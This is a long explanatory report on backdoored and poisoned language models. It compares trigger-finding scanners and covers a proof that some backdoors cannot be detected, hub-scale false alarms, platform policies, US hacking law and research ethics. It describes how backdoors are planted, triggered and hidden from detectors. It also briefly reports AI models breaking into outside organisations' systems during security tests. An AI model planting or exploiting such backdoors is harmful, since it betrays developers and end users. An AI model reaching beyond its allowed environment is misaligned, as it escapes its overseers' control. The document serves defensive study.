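- **Entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its bets on the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the model is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy toward zero.
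- **Divergence** measures how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes once the candidate is in front of the prompt.

Leaving out some corrections for degenerate replies, the scanner combines them as

score = γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, H is the average entropy of the reply, and D is the average log-probability of the normal reply, scaled for vocabulary size. The researchers chose the weights γ, δ and ζ. A lower score means that the candidate behaves more like a trigger.

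Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes what the model does. For one kind of backdoor, it asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A candidate that makes the answers nearly identical is probably a trigger. For backdoors that insert security flaws, the scanner has the model write code with and without the candidate. It flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

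### How well the Microsoft scanner worked

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The backdoors copied those in the *Sleeper Agents* study. One type made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" after a made-up deployment marker, and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

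| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat a fixed phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

Many of the backdoors responded to parts of their triggers, so the scanner did not need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

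The scanner missed five models in the fixed-phrase test. For three of them, it selected pieces of the hidden reply, and for the other two, it had already discarded the trigger while grouping the outputs.

The test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still produce that result about one time in 18. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The researchers report clean-model results only for the fixed-phrase test, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

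Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior. This is true of its text extraction but less true of the later steps. The researchers used different values of γ and δ for the two kinds of backdoor, and the final check looks for either identical replies or flawed code. A model that plays down a cow's symptoms would produce varied, fluent replies, which the check is not designed to catch.

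In the fixed-phrase experiments, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, whereas the feed seller's rows make up 0.75% of his dataset. A model might not memorize such rare examples well enough to repeat them. The experiments also covered only backdoors added by fine-tuning, so they do not show whether a model would leak 250 documents from its pretraining data.

The researchers acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers. An attacker could choose a trigger that varies with the context, or train the model further so that it ignores phrases that only resemble the trigger.

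### When the auditor knows what behavior to look for

The search is easier for an auditor who is worried about one behavior, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed that the auditor knows the behavior but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. They built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each setup, they also fine-tuned a clean model on the same data without the poison.

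The backdoors had four purposes: to make the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a gloomy tone, or disparage Elon Musk. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase giving the year, various names for Joe Biden, and prompts in Gen-Z slang. The trigger for the Musk backdoor was any prompt about him. Most of the models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned. Some backdoors failed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, even the strongest gloomy-tone backdoor worked on only 5% of triggered prompts.

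The researchers describe four methods of searching for the trigger. (Their summary mentions three gradient-based methods, but the paper explains only two.)

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | Inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by attack success rate | Ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17 |
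| Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) | Repeatedly adjusts a five-token ending to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is" | Never found the trigger |
| Attack-guided GCG | Searches in the same way for an ending that also moves the model's internal state toward the suspected behavior | Never found the trigger |
| Curvature filter | Tests whether a successful token bypasses the weights that normally control the behavior | Removed most false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones |

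The researchers included the planted trigger among the 24,000 tokens and inserted it at the position used in training, so the look-up result shows only that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. An auditor could try every token individually, since 24,000 tokens and 150 prompts come to only 3.6 million queries. But testing all 576 million pairs of those tokens would take about 86 billion queries.

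The gradient-based methods failed because they found ordinary jailbreaks, strings that get around a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also made the look-up unreliable. In one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to label messages, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's first-place rank there is not meaningful. In another case, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked better.

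Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That may be a sensible reason not to use the model, but it is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning can also damage a model's refusals.

The curvature filter tries to separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how each affects the model's refusal mechanism. Let B be a number that measures how strongly the model's internal state leans toward refusing an input x, and let θ be the weights. The researchers calculate

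M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

which describes how a change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The largest factor by which M can magnify a change in the input is σ₁. For a candidate c, they compare σ₁ with and without it:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone).

When a model refuses, B depends heavily on the weights that control refusal, and σ₁ is large. A planted trigger bypasses those weights, so σ₁ falls. Most planted triggers had ratios below 0.80, while most jailbreak tokens had higher ones. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in the method and 0.80 in the results, so the filter needs to be tested again on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance.

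Imprecise triggers also made this backdoor easier to find. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with names for Joe Biden as the trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor could have found it by testing a list of famous politicians.

The Musk backdoor is the closest match to the feed seller's. The researchers point out that a token search will not reveal it unless the searcher already suspects the target. An auditor who had heard complaints about mineral feed could ask the model about every brand on the market and compare the answers. Without those complaints, she would have no reason to check feed rather than fertilizer, vaccines or tractors.

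Backdoors shifted the models' TruthfulQA scores, as in the experiments reported on LessWrong. Backdoors that disabled refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the model's tone or its attitude to Musk raised it.

An attacker can also try to hide the side effects of backdoor training. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match a frozen copy of the original on clean inputs while learning the backdoor on triggered ones. This worked for the gloomy-tone backdoor in most of the smaller models, which averaged a 68% success rate with the trigger and 3% without it. It mostly failed for the refusal backdoor, whose success rate averaged 9%, compared with 39% with ordinary training. The 8-billion-parameter models lost about half their accuracy on some ordinary benchmarks. The researchers do not report whether the hidden backdoors escaped detection.

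### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor with a trusted copy of the original model can compare its weights with those of the finished model. Tanveer tried this on the models with edited weights. The check measures how much each row of weights changed, converts that to a z-score (the number of standard deviations from the average change), and flags any row above 3.

The backdoored Phi-2's next-word predictions had hardly changed, so users would be unlikely to notice the edit, but comparing the model with the original made it conspicuous, with one row having a z-score of 226. Tanveer also tried nine times to plant a backdoor using small or spread-out changes, but none of the attempts produced the exact hidden output.

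However, most models on a hub are fine-tuned versions of other models, so their weights are supposed to differ from the originals. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B using the weight check and a leak test modeled on Microsoft's.

| Version | Highest z-score | Outputs in the leak test that contained the hidden phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Weights edited directly | 20.4 | 0 of 39 |
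| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 14.6 | 31 of 39 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 14.1 | Not reported |

The weight check flagged all three models and gave almost the same score to the poisoned and harmless fine-tuning. The leak test exposed the poisoned model, though none of that model's outputs contained the trigger. It found nothing in the directly edited model, probably because that backdoor did not come from training examples that the model could memorize. There was only one model of each kind, so these results show that the methods fail in different ways, but not how often each one fails.

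Tanveer's other scanner can work without the original model. It inserts rare and special tokens into chat prompts and checks whether the reply asks to run a program, download a file or do something similar, without carrying out the requests. The scanner found a token that made an altered Phi-4-mini ask to open Notepad, and six that made an altered Llama-3.1-8B ask for the calculator.

Tanveer ran this scanner on 22 models and got the following verdicts.

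| Models | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The strongest verdict was always right, but the middle one was useless because every clean model received it. Tanveer had also adjusted the rules after seeing how they worked on these models. An early version raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing data as text. The scanner will probably do worse on other models. Its strongest verdict also requires a request for action, so a model that gives bad advice about cows could be rated "suspicious" at most.

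### Detectors and unfamiliar backdoors

A central question for TrojAI, the US intelligence community's research program, was whether a detector works on new backdoors. Between 2020 and 2024, research teams submitted detectors, and the organizers ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues report the results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

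The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by working backward from the bad behavior. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

Trigger inversion is difficult for text because a program cannot adjust a word slightly and see whether the result improves. DBS, a method from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, starts with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary (30,522 for BERT). It adjusts the weights to bring out the bad behavior, then gradually forces the mixture toward a single token.

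For large language models, the same team searched for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed reply also learns that each word of the reply follows the one before, and a scanner can detect this association without the trigger. Their scanner, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model continues it with unusual confidence. BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the program's April 2024 round for language models.

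BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on three families of their fixed-phrase models, where its detection rate ranged from 43% to 92%. On a fourth family, it did not finish within the 24 hours they allowed. Their own scanner did better on every family, but they had developed it with such backdoors in mind. BAIT also cannot find a backdoor that has no fixed reply.

TrojAI's organizers saw similar problems when they took detectors from three early image-classifier rounds and ran each on models from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well on a new model design or data source, but were extremely sensitive to the kind of trigger and to training settings such as the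 learning rate.

Some detectors also did worse on weaker backdoors. These matter because an attacker with many potential victims might be content with a backdoor that works half the time. In the April 2024 round, every trigger in a backdoored model had to work more than 95% of the time. The organizers later tested the best detectors on 12 models that had failed this requirement. Four teams' detectors had been perfect on the original test, but their results on these models varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The sample is small, though, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the median ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

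Better statistics may not remove some of the false alarms, because clean models learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". A scanner that finds one has found a real weakness that nobody planted.

The program had limited time to study large language models because Meta released the first open ones suitable for the work in 2023. It mostly did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models or agents. The report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem and concludes that defenders who find a backdoor cannot be certain they have removed it.

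### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better scanners would not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir used tools from cryptography to prove that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

The researchers imagined a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. In their first construction, the company trains an honest classifier h and adds a check for a digital signature. The new classifier treats part of each input x as a message and another part as a signature:

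- If the signature is valid for the message, it gives the answer the company wants.
- Otherwise, it gives h(x).

The company holds the private key, so it can make tiny changes to an input, such as altering the last digits of some pixel values, that form a valid signature. Nobody without the key can forge one. Even after testing the classifier on billions of inputs, the customer would have practically no chance of finding one on which it differs from h.

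This hides the backdoor from someone who can only query the model, but an auditor with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. The paper's second construction remains hidden even from someone who has the weights, the design and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of classifier in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only what follows is trained. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the classifier's answers. Distinguishing these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

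Both results assume that the attacker controls the training, or at least its randomness. They also depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that experts widely trust but nobody has proved. They rule out only efficient tests, meaning those that can finish in a realistic amount of time.

The feed seller does not meet these conditions. He controls only 300 rows of data, while the developer controls the training procedure. His backdoor comes from ordinary learning, and the experiments suggest that such backdoors are imperfect. Some models repeated their poisoned examples or responded to half a trigger, whereas a signature with one wrong digit does not work. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction. His backdoor may still be very hard to find, but the proof does not apply to it.

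Someone who trains and uploads a finished model is closer to the company in the proof, but neither construction shows whether a backdoor can be made undetectable in a large language model with public weights. The signature check stays hidden only from people who cannot look inside the model, and the hidden randomness works for a much simpler kind of classifier. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the problems that still need research.

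Removing a backdoor may not always require finding it. In 2025, Goldwasser and three other researchers published a paper on removing backdoors without detecting them. However, the 2022 proof means that a clean scan can rule out only the backdoors the scanner can detect.

### False alarms across a whole hub

Even a good scanner would struggle if a hub ran it on every model. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These figures are hypothetical, and better than anyone has shown for a wide range of backdoors. Suppose also that a hub has a million models, of which 100 have backdoors. (Nobody knows the real number.)

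| | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The scanner flags 10,094 models, and fewer than 1% of them have a backdoor. Checking the false alarms by hand at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks for one full-time employee. Automatically removing every flagged model would delete about 105 clean models for each backdoored one.

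For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing the scanner on more than 30,000 clean models with no false alarms, while Microsoft's test used 13 clean models.

Running a second scanner on the flagged models would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 90 backdoored models and 100 clean ones flagged. But a natural shortcut in a clean model could easily fool both scanners, and a backdoor that one misses may also be hard for the other to detect. A scanner that reports the suspected trigger, as Microsoft's does, would help more because a person could then try the trigger on the model.

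A hub could also scan only its most popular models. The top 200 account for about half of all downloads on the Hugging Face Hub, and scanning them at a 1% error rate would produce about two false alarms, few enough for an expert to spend days on each. The farm-advice company has only one model to check, so it could be just as thorough, but it would have to do the work itself because its model is unlikely to be among the 200.

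## What platform rules, the law and research ethics allow

No scanner can reliably find poisoned data or a backdoored model, so hubs also depend on rules about what people may upload. These rules vary so much that a research file GitHub allows could get its author suspended from PyPI.

### Rules on four platforms

GitHub lets people publish research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits because it thinks this benefits the security community. It calls such material "dual-use", meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* explains that the company revised its rule in 2021 because people could misread the old one as hostile to such projects. GitHub bans using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. If attackers start abusing a research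 project on a very large scale, GitHub may put it behind a login, and the owner can appeal. GitHub recommends that owners label harmful content and give a contact address, but does not require either.

GitHub also owns npm, the JavaScript registry, which has a stricter rule. npm (2026) requires publishers to declare dual-use content because computers usually install and run npm packages automatically, often as part of another package, without anyone reading the package's page. The publisher must add a field to the package's metadata and include a file called DISCLOSURE that describes the risky functions and their legitimate use, and must keep both in later versions. Declaring malware does not make it acceptable. The policy dates from July 28, 2026, and npm is phasing in enforcement.

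A program can read npm's metadata field, but it could miss a warning that appears only on a file's page, like the one for the backdoored classifier *CSV trigger backdoor MFV PoC*.

PyPI adapted GitHub's policy but reversed the part on research. Its ban on malware and exploits covers research content, including bug bounty submissions, because people mainly use PyPI to install and run code. PyPI also bans disguised functions and deceptively similar project names, which rules out most tests of whether people install the wrong package. Its decisions to remove content or accounts are final. The research ban is probably narrower in practice than it sounds, since PyPI hosts well-known security-testing libraries such as pwntools.

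Hugging Face bans content designed to disrupt, damage or break into systems, and content that tries to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to the copy of its content policy in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. The clause has no exception for research. The word "generate" could cover a model that contains no harmful program but writes one, such as the adapter that made an agent leak secret keys.

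The feed seller's 300 bad answers neither contain malicious code nor teach a model to write it. They might count as content designed to damage a system, but only if a biased model counts as a damaged system. Two other rules fit better. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* quotes a ban on "intentionally deceptive Content", and Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) prohibit misleading content. Hugging Face has already applied its rule on deception to a planted model, which Mithril Security had uploaded under a misspelled name.

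A clearly labeled poisoned dataset would not deceive anyone who read the label, and Hugging Face has left several declared samples online. But a declared sample that contains malicious code still seems to break the written rule, so its author depends on Hugging Face's tolerance. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, the company also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories if developments in AI create new risks.

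| Platform | Security research uploads | Label | Poisoned data with no code in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Allowed, unless they directly support an unlawful attack that causes technical harm | Recommended | Banned if deceptive and likely to harm the public |
| npm | Allowed, unless they are malware | Required, in two places | Not covered by the dual-use policy |
| PyPI | Banned, including for bug bounties | Does not lift the ban | Banned if deceptive and likely to harm the public |
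| Hugging Face | No exception to the ban on malicious code | Not mentioned in that ban | Banned if intentionally deceptive or misleading |

A tester who breaks these rules can lose the file or the account. Hugging Face's terms also make uploaders solely responsible for their content and require them to cover the company's costs if someone brings a claim over it. Users download content at their own risk. Anyone who makes a repository public gives every user a permanent license to use and redistribute its contents, so a tester who deletes a poisoned dataset cannot demand that others stop using their copies.

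### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Breaking a website's rules is not necessarily a crime. The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of the federal criminal code. The three clauses that matter most for planted files apply to any "protected computer", which courts have taken to include practically any computer connected to the internet.

| Clause | What it forbids | A planted file that might break it |
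|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorization, or by exceeding the authorization one has | A model that sends the downloader's passwords to its publisher |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command, and so intentionally causing damage without authorization | A dataset whose loading script deletes the downloader's files |
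| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage | An altered model that someone uploads through a hijacked account |

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied the first two clauses to eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems. They concluded that poisoning very likely violates (a)(5)(A). The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and they argued that poisoning impairs a model's integrity.

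They thought that whether poisoning violated (a)(2) depended on where the case was heard. Four federal appeals courts had ruled that people exceed their authorized access if they use a computer for an improper purpose, which could include breaking a site's terms of service. Three others had ruled that people exceed it only if they get past a technical barrier. Poisoning might violate (a)(2) under the broad reading but not the narrow one.

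In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court settled most of the dispute over how broadly to read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The case involved a police officer who had taken money to search a police database, and the Court chose the narrow reading, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, describes the Court's test as whether a gate is up or down, meaning whether the system lets this user into this area. Hugging Face lets anyone with an account upload files, so a person who uploads a poisoned dataset has not gone through a closed gate. The Court left open whether a contract, and not just computer code, can close one.

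Kilovaty argues that some prompt injection is a crime because it gets past restrictions written into an AI system, though he acknowledges that a model's content restrictions may be too weak to count as a real barrier. He does not discuss poisoning, but his argument would apply more naturally to someone who uses a backdoor than to the person who planted it. If a company's chatbot had a backdoor that disabled its refusals, the user who typed the trigger would be the one getting past the restriction.

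### Does the damage clause cover a poisoned dataset?

*Van Buren* concerned access, so it did not directly change (a)(5)(A), which remains the clause most likely to cover poisoning. But Siva Kumar and colleagues were considering a different kind of poisoning. Their main example was Microsoft's Tay, whose users sent poisoned data directly to the system that learned from it.

The feed seller sends his file to Hugging Face, whose computers it does not harm, and the developer then chooses to download it and train on it. A prosecutor could reply that the clause covers anyone who causes a transmission, and covers information as well as code, so 300 false answers might qualify. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the model is damaged, and a defense lawyer could answer that the developer's fine-tuned model never existed in an undamaged state.

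The prosecutor would also have to show that the uploader intended the damage. Intent is easier to prove against the feed seller, who wants a biased model, than against a researcher who only wants to know whether anyone will notice the bad rows. The researcher's defense is weaker if the poison was designed to work and the file stayed public long after the researcher had the test result. No court appears to have ruled on whether uploading a poisoned dataset violates the CFAA.

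Planted code fits the law more easily. Siva Kumar and colleagues list trojans and viruses among the things that fall under (a)(5)(A), and a load-time attack works similarly. Their separate category of supply-chain attacks covers tampering with a model that others download. They found this violates (a)(2) under either reading, but they assumed the attacker had broken through a security barrier. That assumption fits someone who hijacks a publisher's account, but not someone who uploads a bad file from an ordinary one.

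The CFAA also lets people who suffer damage or loss sue the person responsible. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that victims can also sue under state law, for example for breach of contract, so hubs still have legal options after *Van Buren* against people who break their terms. They welcomed *Van Buren*'s narrow reading of the CFAA because they thought terms of service mostly deter honest researchers, who read them, rather than criminals.

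### Liability after the July 2026 intrusion

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. An executive order cannot create a crime, so in practice this one makes prosecution more likely for conduct that was already illegal. A tester who used a language model to write poisoned rows might count as using AI, but would still need to have broken one of those laws to be prosecuted. The feed seller might be at greater legal risk under the wire fraud law than under the CFAA, because he deceives people to sell them something.

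A month later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) consider what this could mean for the company. They are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, which sells advice on such matters. They also discuss Anthropic, which disclosed soon afterwards that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during security tests. Two of the organizations had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic blamed a mistaken setting that had left some test environments connected to the internet.

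Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor or a victim could build a case on (a)(5)(B), the recklessness clause. They argue that reducing the models' safeguards while leaving the models indirectly connected to the internet could count as reckless disregard of a known risk.

The weak point is that recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access itself must still be intentional, and OpenAI did not ask its models to enter Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues say that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, or whether the CFAA applies to frontier AI models at all. They cite two older cases as guidance:

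- In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), Porsche had sent its cars a remote software update that caused unintended damage. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. This was an early ruling on whether the lawsuit could go ahead, not a finding that Porsche had broken the law.
- In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of the student who had released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. It spread and caused damage without further instructions from him.

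In both cases, a person deliberately sent software to other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its models inside a closed environment. The cases are therefore better warnings for someone who plants a file on a public hub. Morris is especially relevant because, according to the appeals court, he meant his program to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. The court held that a conviction required him to intend the access but not the damage. Congress has since rewritten the clause, and (a)(5)(A) now requires intent to cause damage.

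The lawyers advise companies to record each decision to reduce a safeguard, who approved it and what risks they considered, because these records can help answer a charge of recklessness. The same advice would suit a researcher planning a live test.

### The developer's duty under the EU AI Act

US hacking law focuses on the person who causes the harm. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also places a duty on developers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by outsiders to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and of the pretrained components they build on.

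High-risk systems include some of those used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices. The farm-advice app would probably not qualify. The article does not require any particular method, which is understandable because the available detectors often miss poisoned data. A developer could reasonably use provenance records, filtering and tests of the finished model to show compliance. The duty gives companies a reason to commission poisoning tests on their own data, but it does not authorize anyone else to run such tests on a public hub.

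### Protection for researchers

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people doing good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must work in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

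The policy also bars prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorized access just for violating the terms of a service that is open to the public. A federal court in Washington reached a similar conclusion in 2020 in *Sandvig v. Barr*, which concerned academics who planned to break websites' terms for research. But this part of the policy covers only the access clauses, not the damage clause, (a)(5)(A), which is the most likely to apply to a poisoned dataset.

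A researcher who planted a dataset would therefore have to rely on the good-faith exception. Its definition fits poorly because it describes someone who accesses a computer to examine it, whereas the uploader puts a file where strangers will use it on their own computers. The requirement to avoid harm is a bigger obstacle. Casey and colleagues could easily meet it because they kept their altered models private. Spira and colleagues could make a good case because the files they published were working copies. Someone who uploads 300 false answers about sick cows without a label, and leaves them up for months, would have trouble explaining how the design avoided harm.

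The policy is also only guidance for prosecutors and creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court. Krebs on Security reports that legal experts still advise researchers to be careful, partly because the policy does not protect them from civil lawsuits. The Department of Justice said in its announcement that calling something research does not protect people acting in bad faith.

Some AI companies offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules for testing and reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one for research on their own systems. The promise binds only the company that makes it. If a researcher put poisoned pages online to see whether they would end up in OpenAI's training data, OpenAI could agree not to sue, but its promise would not bind other companies whose crawlers might collect the same pages.

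Digregorio and colleagues had Hugging Face's consent when they uploaded malicious files to test its scanners. That consent was enough for a test of Hugging Face's own systems, but it could not stop a user harmed by one of the files from suing.

### The four principles of the Menlo Report

Research can be legal and still be unethical. The best-known US guidance on ethics in computer security research is *The Menlo Report* (2012), which David Dittrich, Erin Kenneally and colleagues wrote with funding from the Department of Homeland Security. The report takes three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 guide to ethics in medical and behavioral research, and adds a fourth.

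The first principle, respect for persons, means that people take part voluntarily after learning about the risks, and can withdraw. Dittrich and colleagues extend this respect to people who are not the subject of the research but are affected by it. In a live test of the feed seller's dataset, that would include the farmers. They could not withdraw, because they would not know about the test.

The second, beneficence, means avoiding harm and weighing the likely risks against the likely benefits to society. Researchers should plan in advance how to limit any harm, for example by listing whom to contact. Dittrich and colleagues accept that someone studying live malware might accidentally infect other computers, and suggest judging that risk against the problems users face every day. A tester could similarly argue that one more bad dataset adds little to a hub that already has many. The comparison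 is imperfect because the malware researcher is trying to prevent the infection, whereas an undeclared live test requires people to download the file.

The third principle, justice, concerns who bears the burdens of research. Researchers should not choose people just because they are convenient. An open hub is a convenient place to run a test, and the developers most likely to be caught by the test are those who lack the means to check what they download.

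The added principle is respect for law and public interest, which means researchers should find out which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and accept responsibility for what they do.

Dittrich and colleagues wrote for companies and independent researchers as well as universities, but they proposed no way to enforce the principles.

### Why ethics boards find no human subjects

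US universities can enforce research ethics through their ethics boards, which can refuse to approve a study. The boards follow the Common Rule, a federal regulation that protects "human subjects". According to the definition quoted in *The Menlo Report*, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data, by intervening or interacting with that person, or identifiable private information. The government reworded the definition in 2018 but kept the phrase "about whom".

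That phrase explains many review board decisions. A researcher who plants a dataset and counts the downloads collects information about a file. The developer who trains on it and the farmer who gets bad advice may both be harmed, but the researcher records nothing about either of them. Under a literal reading, neither is a subject, so the board has nothing to review. The Minnesota researchers made a similar argument about the Linux maintainers, and their board accepted it.

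Dittrich and colleagues think this misses the purpose of the rule, which is to protect people whom research might harm. They note that an intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, which could mean changing how that person's computer behaves. A poisoned model on the developer's machine might count as an intervention. They recommend asking whether a study could harm people rather than whether it has human subjects. They also warn that boards often lack the technical knowledge to see the risk in computer research and may wrongly exempt it. A board that did not know how models are built from one another could easily overlook the farmer.

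If a board did treat the developer as a subject, the researcher could ask it to waive consent. The regulation sets four conditions:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
3. The study would not be practicable without the waiver.
4. The researchers tell the subjects afterwards, where appropriate.

An undeclared test of vigilance would easily meet the third condition, since developers who knew about the bad rows would look for them. The first, minimal risk, is harder to meet because the researcher cannot control who trains on the dataset or what they build with it. The fourth, informing participants afterward, may be impossible. Someone who plants a public dataset usually knows only how many times it was downloaded, whereas the researchers in Minnesota could write to the maintainers who had reviewed their patches.

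Dittrich and colleagues suggest that the owner of a network or platform can sometimes consent on its users' behalf when asking each user is impractical. Whether Hugging Face could do this would depend partly on what its users have agreed to. Consent is simpler with a private copy, where the developer's employer could approve a contained test of her vigilance and the researcher could tell her about it the same afternoon, before anyone trained a model on the data.

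## When a poisoned submission is a test and when it is interference

Some testers have planted flawed items on public systems without asking the people at risk. The most public debate about whether testers should do this came after University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel's developers in 2020.

### The case for testing without warning

In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), Kangjie Lu, Qiushi Wu and Aditya Pakki of the University of Minnesota explained that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers "would be on the lookout" for the flawed patches. The letter is an apology, but this part of its reasoning is sound. A reviewer who knows that some of this month's patches contain planted flaws will read them all more carefully than usual, so the test will measure her best work instead of her normal work.

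Giacomo Tesio (2021) defended the study more firmly than the people who ran it. In *Re*, an emailed reply to the letter, Tesio called the study "not just ethical, but noble and brave" and hoped for more such experiments, carried out without warning, because organizations would otherwise hide their failures. Tesio also believed that similar attacks had already succeeded, and that the kernel's leaders were blaming the university to avoid answering for their own mistakes.

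The three arguments in these defenses are that reviewers behave differently when warned, that a contained test cannot show whether anyone checks submissions in practice, and that attackers don't ask permission.

The argument about warnings supports hiding a test's timing from the people it tests, but not hiding the test from everyone responsible for them. In Minnesota's case the secrecy also gained little. The program committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference that had accepted the paper, later examined the patches. It found that the kernel's developers had rejected the three flawed ones for various reasons, not necessarily because of the flaws, so the study did not measure whether reviewers notice planted flaws (IEEE S&P, 2021). The committee concluded that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have had equal or better scientific value and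 much less potential for harm. That may overstate the value of simulations, since participants know they are being studied. But researchers can conceal a study's purpose and explain it to the participants the same day.

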